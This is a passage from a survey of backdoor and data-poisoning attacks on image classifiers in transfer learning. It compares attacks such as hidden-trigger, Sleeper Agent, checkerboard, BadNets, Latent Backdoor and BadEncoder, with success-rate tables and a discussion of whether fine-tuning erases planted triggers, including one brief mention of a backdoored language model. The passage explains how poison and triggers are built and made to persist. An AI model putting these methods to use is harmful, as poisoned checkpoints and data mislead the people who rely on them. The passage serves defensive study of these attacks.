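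Their main benchmark compares six attacks, only two of which plant backdoors: the hidden-trigger attack and the "clean-label backdoor", which distorts target-class pictures to make their natural features less useful and then adds a faint trigger. The other four have no trigger and are meant to make the network misclassify one particular test picture. Feature collision gives the poisoned pictures features close to those of that test picture, while Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope surround it with poisoned pictures in feature space. Witches' Brew is meant to steer the weight updates during training.

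For CIFAR-10, Schwarzschild and colleagues froze a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the "known" condition, the attacker had the user's exact backbone. In the "unknown" condition, the attacker prepared the poison on a ResNet-18, but the user had a different convolutional network, either a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. They trained the from-scratch networks on all 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned.

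For TinyImageNet, the network was pretrained on half the classes, and its head was then trained on the other half with 250 poisoned pictures. Training from scratch used all 200 classes and also 250 poisoned pictures. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the network assigned the chosen test picture to the attacker's class. In the two backdoor attacks, that picture included the trigger.

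| Attack | CIFAR-10, known backbone | CIFAR-10, unknown backbone | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known backbone | TinyImageNet, unknown backbone | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | not tested | not tested | 32.0 |
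| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Attacks that work through feature similarity succeeded far more often when the attacker knew the exact frozen backbone. With that knowledge, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of CIFAR-10 trials and every TinyImageNet trial. Without it, the CIFAR-10 success rate was 8.5%.

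The two backdoor attacks did much worse, and their results provide little evidence about whether pretraining makes backdoors easier to plant. After transfer, the ResNet-18 was 80.4% accurate on CIFAR-10. A classifier with that accuracy and no backdoor would assign an image to the attacker's class about 2.2% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The hidden-trigger attack's 10% is higher, but a second table in the paper lists only 2% for the known backbone and 4% for unknown ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 out of 255, half as much as Saha and colleagues allowed, which probably contributed to the poor results.

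The transfer and from-scratch columns are not a matched comparison. On CIFAR-10, both training sets had 1% of their pictures poisoned, but training from scratch used 20 times as many pictures and could update every weight. Users with little data also have a good reason to prefer transfer. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same 2,500 pictures used for transfer was only 59.7% accurate, more than 20 percentage points below the pretrained one.

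Using a less common checkpoint is not a dependable defence either, because an attacker can prepare the poison on several networks at once so that it does not rely on the peculiarities of any one. When 250 of the 2,500 training pictures were poisoned, preparing them on several networks raised feature collision's success rate against unknown backbones from 17% to 69%. The hidden-trigger attack, which Schwarzschild and colleagues prepared on a single network, stayed at 6% with the same number of poisoned pictures.

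In a separate set of their tests, with larger pixel changes, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 80% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but in only 2% against one pretrained on CIFAR-100. The pretrained backbone may not be the reason for this difference. The CIFAR-100 backbones had been trained with normalisation, random crops and flips, and adding these techniques to training from scratch also reduced the attack's success, from 86% in the original set-up to 1%.

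### Hidden triggers without a shared checkpoint

Training from scratch does not rule out hidden triggers. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on networks that start from random weights. It makes small pixel changes to some training pictures, chosen so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled pictures with the trigger would. The attack could not rely on matching features, because the features of a network trained from scratch change throughout training.

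The attacker still needs a surrogate to estimate that direction. Souri and colleagues trained one on clean CIFAR-10 and retrained it several times on the poisoned data while preparing the attack, to keep it closer to the network the user would end up with. Retraining raised the ASR against ResNet-18 from 63.5% to 85.3%. They poisoned 1% of the training images and measured the ASR on triggered images from one source class.

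They also ran the older attacks under the same conditions, with every network trained from scratch. The table gives ASRs in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 3.50 | 3.76 | 5.02 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2.78 | 3.50 | 4.70 |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84 | 75.96 | 86.60 |

The hidden-trigger attack failed almost completely, as expected if it depends on a stable copy of the user's features. Sleeper Agent succeeded with a surrogate that had the same architecture as the user's network but different weights. It was much weaker when the architectures also differed. Poison prepared on a single ResNet-18 had an ASR of 29.1% against MobileNetV2 and 32.0% against VGG11. Using several surrogates, none with the user's architecture, raised the ASR to between 42.4% and 63.1%, depending on the user's network.

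Starting from random weights therefore denies the attacker an exact copy of the network but does not stop the attack. It does make the attack more work, because Souri and colleagues had to train their surrogates on the same dataset as the victim's network, whereas an attacker with a public checkpoint already has a trained backbone.

### A pattern that needs no surrogate

Some triggers work even if the attacker knows nothing about the user's network. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness. A checkerboard that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker therefore stands out statistically from almost any picture. The attacker adds it to some pictures of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

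The checkerboard pattern was effective when the network was trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with 20 of the 50,000 training images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255, the attack had an ASR of 95.72% on a ResNet-18. Random noise of the same strength had an ASR of 0.64%. Before any poisoning, the network assigned only 5.20% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so it had learned its response from the poisoned data.

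Yang and colleagues then tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-S (a more recent convolutional network) and Swin-T (a vision transformer). They gave each a new, randomly initialized head and fine-tuned all the weights on IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They had poisoned 520 of the 129,395 training images (40% of the target class), changing each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. The table compares the results with those of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on IN-100 with the same amount of poison. All figures are percentages, and the ASR excludes the target class.

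| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | ASR, trigger as in training | ASR, trigger 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | random | 69.94 | 83.76 | 98.14 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.85 | 82.13 | 96.93 |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet | 83.19 | 84.51 | 97.68 |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 80.98 | 79.21 | 91.56 |

The pretrained networks were at least ten points more accurate on clean pictures, but they learned the backdoor about as well. Even modest protection from pretraining should have been visible, because the attack is sensitive to the amount of poison. With 460 poisoned pictures instead of 520, the ResNet-18's ASR was only 59.23%. If pretraining had cancelled the effect of an eighth of the poison, the ASR might have fallen by more than 20 points.

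However, the comparison is not properly matched. The networks differ in architecture, optimizer and learning rate. The pretrained networks also used smaller batches, so they took about 202,000 training steps in 100 epochs, compared with about 51,000 for the ResNet-18. Their larger size and longer training could have offset a protective effect of the checkpoints. If pretraining mainly delays a backdoor, as Wang and colleagues' pilot suggests, the delay might have ended long before training did.

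Yang and colleagues add that ImageNet pretraining had already covered all the classes in IN-100, so the experiment measures continued training on familiar classes rather than transfer to new ones. The checkpoints had almost certainly trained on clean copies of the poisoned pictures, which should have given them especially strong natural features for the task. According to Wang and colleagues' explanation, such features protect a network, so the high ASR fits poorly with it, at least over a long training run.

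Another observation by Yang and colleagues suggests that pretraining could even increase the risk. Among six architectures trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, those that learned the task better usually learned the backdoor better too. DenseNet-121 had 95.53% clean accuracy and a 98.83% ASR, while a small vision transformer had 83.81% and 35.77%. But these networks differ in much more than accuracy, so the pattern may not hold when pretraining makes a single architecture more accurate.

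The checkerboard alternates at every pixel, so averaging neighbouring pixels weakens it. Strong blurring reduced the ASR on IN-100 to between 10% and 13%. This matters for small-image work because shrinking a photograph after the attacker has poisoned it would probably have a similar effect. An attacker who anticipates this can use larger squares. With squares two pixels wide and 650 poisoned pictures, the ASR after the same blurring was 53% to 56%.

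### Wrong labels and the choice of layers

Most of these attacks keep correct labels to avoid detection. A person can spot mislabelled poison more easily, but good natural features should offer much less protection against it. A network that confidently recognises the cat in a picture labelled "airplane" has a large training error on that picture, which pushes it to learn the trigger.

Saha and colleagues compared the two types of poison on the frozen AlexNet, using the BadNets method for the mislabelled poison. Each ASR below, in percent, is 100 minus the reported accuracy on triggered source-class pictures.

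| Poisoned pictures | Visible trigger, wrong label | Hidden trigger, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| 400 | 77.7 | 78.6 |

Both types of poison gave nearly the same results, which makes sense if a hidden-trigger picture affects the head as a mislabelled one does. Freezing the clean backbone did not defend against either. The theory left open whether frozen features would respond to a small patch strongly enough for a new head to learn the backdoor. AlexNet's ImageNet features evidently did, at least for this patch, which covered less than 2% of the picture.

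Mislabelled poison also works when users fine-tune ImageNet networks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-50 and two sizes of NASNet on CIFAR-10 and on a five-class set of flower photographs. They replaced a tenth of the target class with triggered pictures from the other classes, or about 1% of the CIFAR-10 data and 2% of the flower data. Excluding target-class pictures, the ASR was above 60% for several combinations of network and trigger.

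How well the backdoor worked depended heavily on the network and the trigger. Black squares worked best on the flowers, and a fixed square and a pattern of faint stripes worked best on CIFAR-10. On the flowers, the more accurate networks were generally more vulnerable, and the smaller NASNet was by far the most resistant. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate networks were also the most resistant, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues saw. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a network will learn a backdoor.

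Truong and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights, as Cinà and colleagues did in their Imagenette experiments. Both studies show that clean pretrained weights do not prevent a backdoor when the labels are wrong, but neither can show whether random weights would have been better or worse.

The main danger with linear probing is that the attacker may know the exact backbone. Correct labels then don't guarantee that the data is safe, because an image can look right to a person and still have the features of another class. Full fine-tuning makes this kind of clean-label poison less reliable, but it also lets the network learn new features for a trigger such as the checkerboard, which does not depend on the checkpoint. If pretraining does protect users, it is most likely to do so when they fully fine-tune on correctly labelled poison, ideally with a short training run. Even for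 that case, the direct evidence is Wang and colleagues' semi-supervised pilot.

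## Experiments with a backdoored checkpoint and clean training data

Backdoors that were not designed to survive later training usually weaken when a user trains the network on clean images. But the results range from complete disappearance to almost complete survival, sometimes at the same learning rate. Very few experiments transfer a network from ImageNet to CIFAR or TinyImageNet, so most of the evidence about small images is indirect.

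### From US to Swedish traffic signs

In the *BadNets* paper, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that sorts US traffic signs into three groups. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. In the version they apparently used for the transfer experiment, the poisoned signs had random wrong labels, and the trigger cut the network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

They then adapted the network to five groups of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained all three fully connected layers from random weights on clean Swedish images. The table shows the accuracy on Swedish signs, in percent.

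| Starting network | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, trigger response amplified 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the first drop. A user who tested only clean images would have preferred the backdoored network, which was slightly more accurate on them.

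To make the amplified versions, Gu and colleagues found the neurons in the last convolutional layer that fire only when the trigger is present, and multiplied their input weights. The 25% average drop in the paper's abstract comes from amplification by a factor of 20, not from the plain backdoor. Amplification also lowers accuracy on clean signs, and beyond a factor of 50, the gap between clean and triggered accuracy hardly grows.

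The convolutional layers were frozen, so the user's training could not change the trigger neurons. The experiment therefore measures how much of a fully preserved trigger response passes through new final layers. Without amplification, only a modest part did, which fits the theoretical argument that new final layers have no learned link from the trigger to any class. The experiment did not test how full fine-tuning would affect the trigger neurons.

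### Ten backdoored ImageNet networks

Matsuo and Takemoto (2022) tested full fine-tuning in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*. They trained ten clean ImageNet networks from the Keras library for ten epochs each on 100,000 ImageNet pictures. A tenth of these pictures had a white 5×5 square near the lower right corner and the label "tench", a kind of fish. The pictures were 224 or 299 pixels wide, so the square covered less than 0.05% of the area. After this training, the networks classified about 95% of pictures with the square as tench, compared with about 0.1% for the clean networks.

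Matsuo and Takemoto then replaced the head and trained every layer on clean images, at a learning rate of 0.001. They did this for four tasks:

- detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (1,800 training images)
- sorting aerial photographs into four kinds of emergency and "normal" (3,446)
- recognising George W. Bush among other people (840)
- telling minors from adults (2,073)

As a control, they fine-tuned the clean ImageNet networks in the same way. The ordinary error rates of the clean and backdoored versions differed by less than five points in every case.

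None of these tasks has a "tench" class, so Matsuo and Takemoto reported the class with the highest attack success rate (ASR) for each network and task. They counted all triggered test images, including those already in that class. The table shows these rates in percent. The parameter counts are those of the standard ImageNet versions, and the "normal left out" column is a calculation explained below.

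| Network | Parameters (millions) | X-rays | Aerial | Aerial, "normal" left out | Bush | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 22.9 | 100 | 98.4 | at least 94 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Inception v3 | 23.9 | 100 | 99.3 | at least 97 | 99.5 | 93.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.9 | 100 | 88.8 | at least 59 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 87.4 | 85.8 | at least 48 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.1 | 96.3 | 99.2 | at least 97 | 99.5 | 88.4 |
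| DenseNet-169 | 14.3 | 100 | 77.2 | at least 17 | 98.2 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 97.9 | 75.6 | at least 11 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 56.9 | 69.6 | – | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 51.9 | 70.3 | – | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 50.2 | 72.8 | at least 1 | 51.4 | 59.1 |
| Controls (range) | | 48–55 | 70–72 | | 48–51 | 37–53 |

These numbers need careful reading. In a two-class task the ASRs for the two classes add up to 100%, so the higher one can never be below 50%, even if the trigger does nothing. On the aerial photographs the reported class was always "normal", which makes up 1,540 of the 2,125 test images, or 72.5%. If $\pi$ is the reported class's share of the test images, those images can contribute at most $\pi$ to the total, so

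$$\text{ASR}_{\text{others}} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

By this measure, DenseNet-201's 75.6% on aerial photographs shows only that the network labeled at least 11% of the emergencies "normal". Its ordinary mistakes could account for up to nine of those 11 percentage points. On aerial photographs, the backdoor worked almost completely in three networks, partly in two, and little or not at all in the other five.

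The X-ray result is much more convincing. Four networks reached an ASR of 100%, which means that each gave every triggered X-ray the same label, whichever class it belonged to. The control networks stayed near 50%, so the white square alone does not cause this. Full fine-tuning can evidently leave an ordinary backdoor almost intact.

However, the attacker had little control over the outcome. On X-rays, the trigger pushed Xception and Inception v3 towards "normal", but ResNet-50 and all three DenseNets towards "pneumonia". The original false label seems to matter little. With Inception v3, Matsuo and Takemoto also tried "burrito", "great white shark" and two other labels in place of "tench", and the success rates were similar.

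One explanation is that the poisoned ImageNet training taught the network to give every triggered picture nearly the same features, those of a tench. If fine-tuning doesn't change this part of the backbone, triggered X-rays also get nearly identical features, and the new head assigns them all to one class. The class depends on how the new head happens to classify features that are rare in X-rays.

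Some independent evidence suggests that trigger features in ImageNet networks have low activity on clean images, as the silent-unit argument requires. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, ranked the channels of backdoored networks by their activity on clean ImageNet images. The four channels most closely tied to a BadNets trigger were at about the 20th percentile of activity.

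Lee and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one's answers on clean pictures. The BadNets ASR was 99.11% in the original ResNet-50 but 0.11% in the ResNet-18 that imitated it, about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. Distillation copies only the old network's answers, so the new network does not inherit the quiet channels that a fine-tuned one would.

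The Kyushu set-up also favoured the backdoor in other ways. The learning rate was low, and the optimizer setting that Matsuo and Takemoto list as "decay" lowers it over time in Keras rather than shrinking the weights. The training sets were also small. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning moved the weights much less on about 1,000 flower photographs than on CIFAR-10, so a user with CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would probably change the backbone more than Matsuo and Takemoto did.

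### Are small networks safer?

Matsuo and Takemoto suggest that the backdoor survives in networks that are too large for the new task, because such networks have spare capacity and change little during fine-tuning. They describe VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet as relatively small, and propose using simpler networks as a straightforward defence.

The parameter counts contradict this for the VGG networks, which are by far the largest of the ten. VGG-16 has 17 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, in which the backdoor survived in all four tasks. Most of VGG-16's weights are in its fully connected layers, but its convolutional layers alone have 14.7 million, about twice as many as DenseNet-121's whole backbone. Size could still explain the MobileNet result, but one network is weak evidence for a general rule.

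Other differences might explain the VGG results. Planting the backdoor raised these two networks' ImageNet error by about 20 percentage points, while the other eight lost little accuracy. This damage occurred before the transfer and may have made the backdoor less stable. The Keras VGG networks also lack batch normalisation, which all the others have. According to the theoretical argument given earlier, batch normalisation should make trigger units harder to keep silent, so the difference in survival runs against that argument. Testing VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, at equal accuracy after poisoning, would help separate these causes.

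MobileNet may not have been entirely clean either. In the age task its ASR was 59.1%, well above its control's 36.6%. But the control made more mistakes on ordinary pictures and chose "adult" unusually rarely, so some of that gap may not come from the trigger. The flip rate, which compares each network's answers with and without the trigger, would have shown how much of the gap the trigger caused.

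### Backdoors in the weights and in the architecture

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of backdoor under the same fine-tuning. They trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on 19,829 images of German traffic signs and then fine-tuned it on 3,158 clean images of Belgian ones. All images were 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom left corner. The attack had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

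The BadNets backdoor, created by poisoning the training data, faded slowly during fine-tuning. A "handcrafted" backdoor, created by editing the weights of a finished network, disappeared after a single epoch. The slow fading is consistent with the Kyushu study, where the backdoor was gone from the larger VGG networks by the end. However, the German and Belgian classes correspond one to one, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues selected backdoored networks whose German accuracy fell by at least half when the trigger was present. Both choices probably helped the backdoors last.

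The third backdoor remained throughout because it is in the network's code, not its weights. The attacker adds a connection from the input image directly to a late pooling layer. A fixed calculation on this path gives almost zero for ordinary pictures, but a very large number when very light and very dark pixels occur together in a tiny area. That number swamps the features computed by the rest of the network. Since the path contains nothing trainable, fine-tuning cannot alter it. The backdoor survived even when the user threw away all the weights and trained from scratch on a different dataset.

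A user can easily avoid such a backdoor by building a ResNet-18 from torchvision's own code and loading only the weights. A checkpoint in the narrow sense holds just these weights, not the code that combines them, so the resulting network lacks the attacker's extra path. The weights still work because that path contributed almost nothing on ordinary pictures. The risk comes from running the provider's model code, or from loading a file format that stores the computation together with the weights. Using trusted code does not protect against a BadNets backdoor, which is in the weights themselves.

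### Detection and segmentation

A backdoor can also become useless while remaining in the weights. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) poisoned the ImageNet training of ResNet-50 with seven existing attacks. They then froze the backbone and trained new final stages to detect objects. An attack counted as successful only if the network drew a box around the trigger and labelled it with the target class, such as "banana".

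With 10% of the ImageNet data poisoned, BadNets had an attack success rate of 99.99% in classification but 0.03% in object detection. The highest rate in object detection among the seven attacks was 9.37%, for an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture. Success rates were similarly low when the new task was to outline objects in COCO, another photograph collection.

Fine-tuning cannot have erased the backdoors, because the backbone was frozen. Liu, Zhang and colleagues think the backdoors failed because they depended on the trigger together with its surroundings, whereas a detector judges each region separately. Their own attack, which uses triggers with the texture of the target class and shows them to the network on blank backgrounds, reached 88.20%. That fell below 20% when they also trained the later stages of the backbone for six epochs.

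These low figures do not show that the ordinary triggers were harmless, because a trigger that made the detector overlook a nearby object would still count as a failure by this measure.

### From ImageNet to CIFAR-10

Few experiments directly test what happens when a user fully fine-tunes a backdoored ImageNet network on clean small images. The closest is a watermarking experiment in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), in which the network's owner creates the backdoor by training the network to give secret labels to a set of unusual pictures. The owner can later use them to prove ownership. The watermarked ImageNet network gave the secret label for every picture in the set.

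After all its layers were trained on CIFAR-10 with a new head, the network was 90.53% accurate on CIFAR-10. The secret labels are ImageNet classes, which a ten-class head cannot give, so the owner checks for them by putting the original head back on the fine-tuned backbone. With that head, the network's top answer matched the secret label for 24.0% of the secret pictures, and its top five answers included the label for 52.0%. With 1,000 classes, chance would give about 0.1% and 0.5%. The backbone had therefore lost most of the watermark but kept a considerable part.

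This is limited evidence about an attack, because the test does not show how the user's classifier, which has the new head, would respond. The watermark also consists of whole memorised pictures rather than a patch that works on any image.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, used ImageNet pictures to plant a backdoor with a patch trigger and tested it on CIFAR-10. They pretrained vision transformers on 20 ImageNet classes by hiding most of each picture and having the network fill in the gaps, then trained a new classifier on top of the backbone with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. A single patch on the poisoned pretraining pictures raised the ASR by only 2.83 points over a clean network, probably because the hiding often covered the patch. Nine copies of the patch raised the ASR to 98.89%. Their ASR also counts images that already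 belong to the target class, but these could account for only about ten of those points. The experiment shows that a backdoor planted with ImageNet pictures can work on CIFAR-10, but it does not show how long one would last under full fine-tuning, since the user trains only the added classifier.

A third experiment also uses full fine-tuning and patch triggers but starts from CIFAR-100. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-100, trained an 18-layer ResNet on it and fine-tuned the whole network on clean CIFAR-10. They measured the share of triggered images that the network assigned to a single class, including images that belonged there. For BadNets, this share fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch. It was around 20% after 20 epochs and 22.1% after 100, compared with roughly 10% for a harmless ten-class network.

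Neither the learning rate nor the number of training steps explains the difference from the Kyushu study. Both studies used a learning rate of 0.001, and with batches of 256, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes only 196 steps, fewer than one epoch of Matsuo and Takemoto's aerial photographs. The reason may be the variety of the new images. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles probably activate many of the features a network learned from CIFAR-100, including some that the trigger relies on, and training can then overwrite them. X-rays probably activate far fewer of the features learned from ImageNet. If this is right, backdoors in ImageNet checkpoints should fade faster during training on CIFAR than on medical images, but no experiment described here tests that.

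### Learning rate and training time

Sha and colleagues varied the learning rate only when they fine-tuned networks on the dataset used for the original training. At 0.0001, the ASR stayed high even after 100 epochs. At 0.001, the backdoors generally weakened gradually, but one that blends a faint image into CIFAR-10 pictures still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. At 0.1, the backdoors vanished within one epoch, but accuracy on clean images fell.

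Sha and colleagues therefore tried a learning-rate schedule that repeatedly rises to 0.1 and falls back. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it brought the BadNets ASR down to chance level (9.6%) within three epochs, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. This suggests that the 20% ASR left after ordinary fine-tuning persisted only because the learning rate was too low.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports on a backdoor in a language model that reasons without writing its steps down. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning, the ASR was at least 99% at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, whatever the weight decay. At 0.0001, it was 33% without weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with ten times as much. The sharp change between 0.00003 and 0.0001 agrees with Sha and colleagues' pattern, though the numbers do not carry over to image classifiers. Weight decay does not obviously explain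 the rise from 33% to 69%, which may reflect chance differences between runs.

The same fine-tuning can remove BadNets backdoors from some networks and leave them in others, so a single figure for how well BadNets survives fine-tuning is of little use. *TARE* (2026) compares two sets of CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors, fine-tuned with the same settings on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the first set, which came from a standard benchmark and had 10% poisoned data, fine-tuning removed all 11 backdoors and reduced the average ASR to 1.5%. In the second set, which used a slightly different 18-layer network and 5% poisoned data, fine-tuning removed only one of eight backdoors, and the average ASR was still 37%. The lower poisoning rate may be responsible, since Min and colleagues also found lightly poisoned networks harder to clean.

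### What resizing adds to the uncertainty

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the images were the same size before and after the transfer. Going from ImageNet to CIFAR changes the size, which can break the attack even if the backdoor is still in the weights. An attacker who can only edit 32-pixel files cannot recreate the Kyushu study's 5×5 square, only a larger and blurrier one. It is unknown whether the backdoored network would respond to this version. Matsuo and Takemoto did not have this problem, because their new images were large enough to hold the original trigger.

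A user who keeps the images small and replaces the first convolution may remove part of the trigger detector. In backdoored networks for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that apparently served only to recognise the trigger. Replacing that layer would delete them before any training. In the traffic-sign networks they found no such filters, only the trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer. These neurons would remain after the replacement but receive different signals.

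A low ASR on CIFAR-10 could thus mean that clean training erased the backdoor, or only that the trigger was no longer recognisable when it reached the network. In the second case, an attacker with a larger trigger might still succeed. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by adding the trigger first to the 32-pixel image and then, in a separate test, to the enlarged image, and measuring the ASR for each before and after fine-tuning.

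## Backdoors designed to survive or awaken in fine-tuning

Most attackers in the experiments so far did not design their backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Some attackers do plan for it, by putting the backdoor where fine-tuning is unlikely to change it. Others publish a checkpoint in which the trigger does nothing until the user's own training activates it, so testing the checkpoint reveals no backdoor, even with the right trigger. Each attack depends on a guess about the user, such as which layers they will train or which classes they will need, and most fail when the guess is wrong.

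### Layers the user does not train

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced Latent Backdoor, an attack that assumes the user will freeze most of the network. The attacker guesses a class that the user will add, such as the US stop sign in a network that recognises only German signs. Using a few pictures of that class, the attacker alters the network so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same features at one internal layer as a stop sign does. The attacker then restores the original output layer. The published network has no "stop sign" class, so the trigger has no target class until the user adds one.

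If the user freezes every layer up to the altered one, the later layers receive nearly the same input for triggered pictures as for real stop signs, so later training cannot separate the two. A classifier that recognises real stop signs will then label triggered pictures as stop signs too. In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 96.6% and 100% with at most 50 pictures of the target class, and the average was between 46.6% and 92.4% with a single picture.

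For faces, Yao and colleagues matched the features at the 14th of 16 layers. The attack success rate fell to 0% once the user trained any earlier layer. Jin and colleagues report that it fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained all layers, but training a few more layers than the attacker expected was enough to cause this drop. Yao and colleagues warn that training more layers lowers accuracy when data is scarce, and their user had only about 6,000 pictures of 65 people. A CIFAR-10 user has little reason to limit training to the last layers, since full fine-tuning beat linear probing by an average of 5.5 points in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

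The complete failure is surprising because an ordinary white-square backdoor survived full fine-tuning on X-rays in the Kyushu study. One possible reason for the difference is that Latent Backdoor works only if the features of triggered pictures keep matching those of a particular class. The Kyushu backdoor could work as long as triggered pictures stayed similar to one another, whatever class the new head assigned them.

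*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA, an attack that doesn't require the attacker to guess a class. Alongside its normal pretraining, the network learns to produce a fixed list of features whenever a certain trigger is present, whatever else the picture shows. The user's new head will assign those features to some class, but the attacker can't choose which. They therefore plant several triggers with very different features, hoping to reach every class with at least one.

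Jin and colleagues class NeuBA, like Latent Backdoor, as an attack that relies on frozen layers. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested NeuBA by training the backbone and the new head together. They relied on fine-tuning to change the weights only slightly, and on triggers so rare that the user's data would not disturb the network's response to them. This reasoning resembles the silent-unit argument and fits their results with the language model BERT, where trigger words that occurred in the user's texts worked much less well than rare ones.

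Six small chessboard patches were planted as backdoor triggers in VGG-16 and a vision transformer using 64-pixel ImageNet pictures, and the networks were then fine-tuned on three two-class tasks. The attack success rate was 100% for both classes in every task, excluding images already in the target class. These are the best results for each class across several training runs, so a single trigger in a single run could do worse.

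Batch normalisation weakened the attack. In a VGG-16 that had it, all the triggers tended to lead to the same class, and on pictures of cats and dogs the best ASRs were 53.7% and 80.0%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues saw the same tendency in ResNets. These findings fit better than the Kyushu results with the theory that batch normalisation makes it hard to keep trigger units inactive.

NeuBA also failed when Jin and colleagues fully fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes. The network misclassified 12.71% of pictures with the trigger and 12.30% of those without it.

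### Reused feature extractors

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack on users who freeze the whole backbone and train only a small classifier on its features. The attacker finds a picture of the target class, such as a truck, and alters the backbone so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same features as that reference picture. The features of clean pictures, including the reference picture, stay close to what they were. A classifier that learns to recognise trucks from clean data then labels triggered pictures "truck" as well.

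The table shows ASRs in percent, measured over all test images. The trigger was a white square that covered about 10% of a 32-pixel image or 5% of a 224-pixel one. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house-number digits.

| Backbone pretrained on | User's task | Clean backbone | Backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.38 | 99.73 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.30 | 98.51 |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 10.24 | 99.99 |
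| ImageNet | German traffic signs | 5.47 | 98.93 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 32.28 | 99.93 |

Jia and colleagues added the backdoor to an ImageNet backbone that Google had already published. Unlike the usual ImageNet checkpoints, this backbone was trained on unlabeled images, but the attack acts on features and does not depend on how they were learned. Clean accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly in all three ImageNet tests.

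The attacker has to guess the user's task and target class but needs none of the user's data. The attack's main weakness is that it depends on the user's classifier recognising the reference picture correctly. With three different truck pictures, the ASR was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier misclassified the second and third. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker can avoid this problem by collecting a few pictures. One backbone could also contain backdoors for three tasks at once, each with its own trigger and an ASR above 93%.

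Jia and colleagues kept the backbone frozen in every test, so their results do not show whether the backdoor would survive full fine-tuning. The results are most relevant to users of large modern backbones, whose frozen features already give very high accuracy on CIFAR.

### Updates that strengthen the trigger

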